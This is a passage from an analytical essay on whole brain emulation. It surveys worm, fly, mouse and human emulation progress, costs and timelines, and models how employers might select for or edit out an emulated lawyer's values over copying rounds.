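No selection round can begin until somebody has emulated a worker, and even the simplest brains are still too difficult to emulate. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent model, BAAIWorm, that reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some simple responses to its senses. But according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the best recordings of neural activity cover about half the neurons in worms held still, and less than a third in worms that can crawl freely.

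The most striking results come from fruit flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model based on the wiring of an entire adult fly brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a simple model in which every neuron had the same threshold, delay and other properties. The strength of each connection came from the wiring diagram, multiplied by a single number that the team found by trial and error. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model didn't fly, learn or court.

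Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that a model of a fly's brain correctly predicted which neurons a fly needs in order to start feeding. A very rough copy of the brain was therefore enough to show where someone could intervene in an innate drive. If the same is true of people, engineers might learn to adjust some drives before they can emulate anyone well. It may not be true of learned convictions, because, as Mineault points out, fly brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning has a much larger role in the mammalian cortex.

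Claims about flies have since gone beyond the evidence. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete fly-brain emulation to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from the 2024 paper, and that Eon hadn't released its new work connecting the model to the body. In September, after scientists released a wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code didn't simulate the whole path from sensation to movement. The one that played Beat Saber, for example, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits the exact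 strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells.

Mammals are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of about the same size contains some 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. But according to Schons, they guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and 14,000 graphics processors ran the simulation at 1/120 of normal speed for about five minutes of brain time.

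Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. His optimistic estimates are the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though he says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons's timeline is more believable, because nobody has the wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain, let alone recordings to go with it.

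He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. These would resemble the generic mind that Smigrodzki and Hanson argued about, which an employer could train without copying a real lawyer's faith. If Schons is right, the link between one person's skills and that person's values would appear in emulations only when technicians learned to copy individuals.

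### Whether editing comes before or after copying

Most current brain models can't learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, describes their connections as frozen and estimates that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To do a day's work, the lawyer's emulation would need the rules by which experience strengthens and weakens her synapses, and nobody can yet observe those changes across a living brain in enough detail.

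Errors in these rules could alter her values before anyone tried to edit her. According to the memo, antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect learning or emotion, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same but learns and handles emotions differently. The saved template would still contain the lawyer's loyalties, but copies might drift away from them in the same direction each time they ran.

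Researchers would therefore have to understand a good deal about learning before they could copy a useful worker. Hanson assumed that they could copy first and understand later. Byrnes doubts this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. In a comment on that post, he wrote that if uploads come at all, he expects them to come through reverse engineering, in which scientists work out what the brain's parts do and then write software that does the same. Engineers who had built the lawyer's drives this way would already know how to adjust them, so they could make some edits immediately.

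That knowledge might not explain her convictions. The memo suggests that individuals differ mostly in their wiring and not in the rules of learning, so knowing the rules wouldn't reveal what makes the lawyer religious. In that case, developers could learn to edit drives before emulation arrives but convictions only long afterward.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that scientists will be able to emulate useful parts of brains long before they can emulate a whole person, and that developers of ordinary AI will take advantage of this. Before anyone can run a full human scan, laboratories will have spent years collecting data from insects, mice and monkeys. Developers could train artificial networks to imitate the recorded brain activity, or borrow features of the brain's design. The resulting systems might do a lawyer's work years before whole-person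 emulation is possible, though they wouldn't be copies of anybody.

The essay also warns that if machine learning fills gaps in an emulation, the result might act like a particular person for 30 seconds and then become steadily less human, because it learned from experience differently. An employer who only wanted good contracts might not mind. But the employer would then have the lawyer's skill without her values, whereas whole-mind copying should preserve both.

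This argument assumes that brain data would be useful to AI developers, but it may not be. A design that evolution fitted to living neurons might not help much in software. The essay's author claims no expertise in neuroscience, and the 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would probably bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. But the memo still expects advanced AI to arrive before emulation, simply because AI is progressing much faster. Either way, emulated lawyers would enter a market where other software already drafts contracts, and their values might go through very few rounds of selection because hardly anyone would pay for copies.

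Cost could also delay the first round. One emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 of the graphics processors now used for AI, at roughly $40,000 an hour, according to the memo. This estimate is rough and relies partly on an appendix that the AI model mostly wrote. At that price, running the lawyer around the clock would cost about $350 million a year, and no firm would make a million copies of her. Hardware would have to become tens of thousands of times cheaper before she cost the $10,000 a year assumed in an earlier example.

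Neuroscientists would have all of that time to study the first emulations. The model measures the wait in selection rounds, but many years of research could pass before the first round. Any edits that scientists found in the meantime would be ready when mass copying began. But running 1,000 altered copies for one hour would cost $40 million, which rules out blind trial and error until copies are cheap and favours researchers who have a theory about where to intervene.

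### The inputs that matter most

The most important input is the edit's effect on earnings, net of any damage to skill. If that effect is zero or negative, selection never removes the value, however soon somebody finds the edit. Once an edit exists, a side-by-side trial like the one described earlier should measure the effect fairly easily, at least if it shows up quickly.

When a value costs money, how long it lasts depends most on the wait for an edit that removes it. The lawyer's dislike of weekend work would survive for about 155 rounds if the chance of finding an edit were 5 percent per round, and for about 2,135 if it were 0.05 percent. Raising the gain in earnings from 2 percent to 10 percent shortens the time the edited version takes to spread by only 277 rounds, and a firm that replaces all its copies at once avoids most of that time.

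The chance of finding an edit is also the least known input. The fly results suggest that it could be high from the start for some drives. We have no comparable evidence for a religion or a moral conviction, and even a factor of 100 may understate the uncertainty. The outcome also depends on how long the era lasts. With monthly rounds and Hanson's two years, there would be only 24 rounds. At a 0.5 percent chance per round, there would then be almost a 90 percent chance that the era ended before anyone found the edit.
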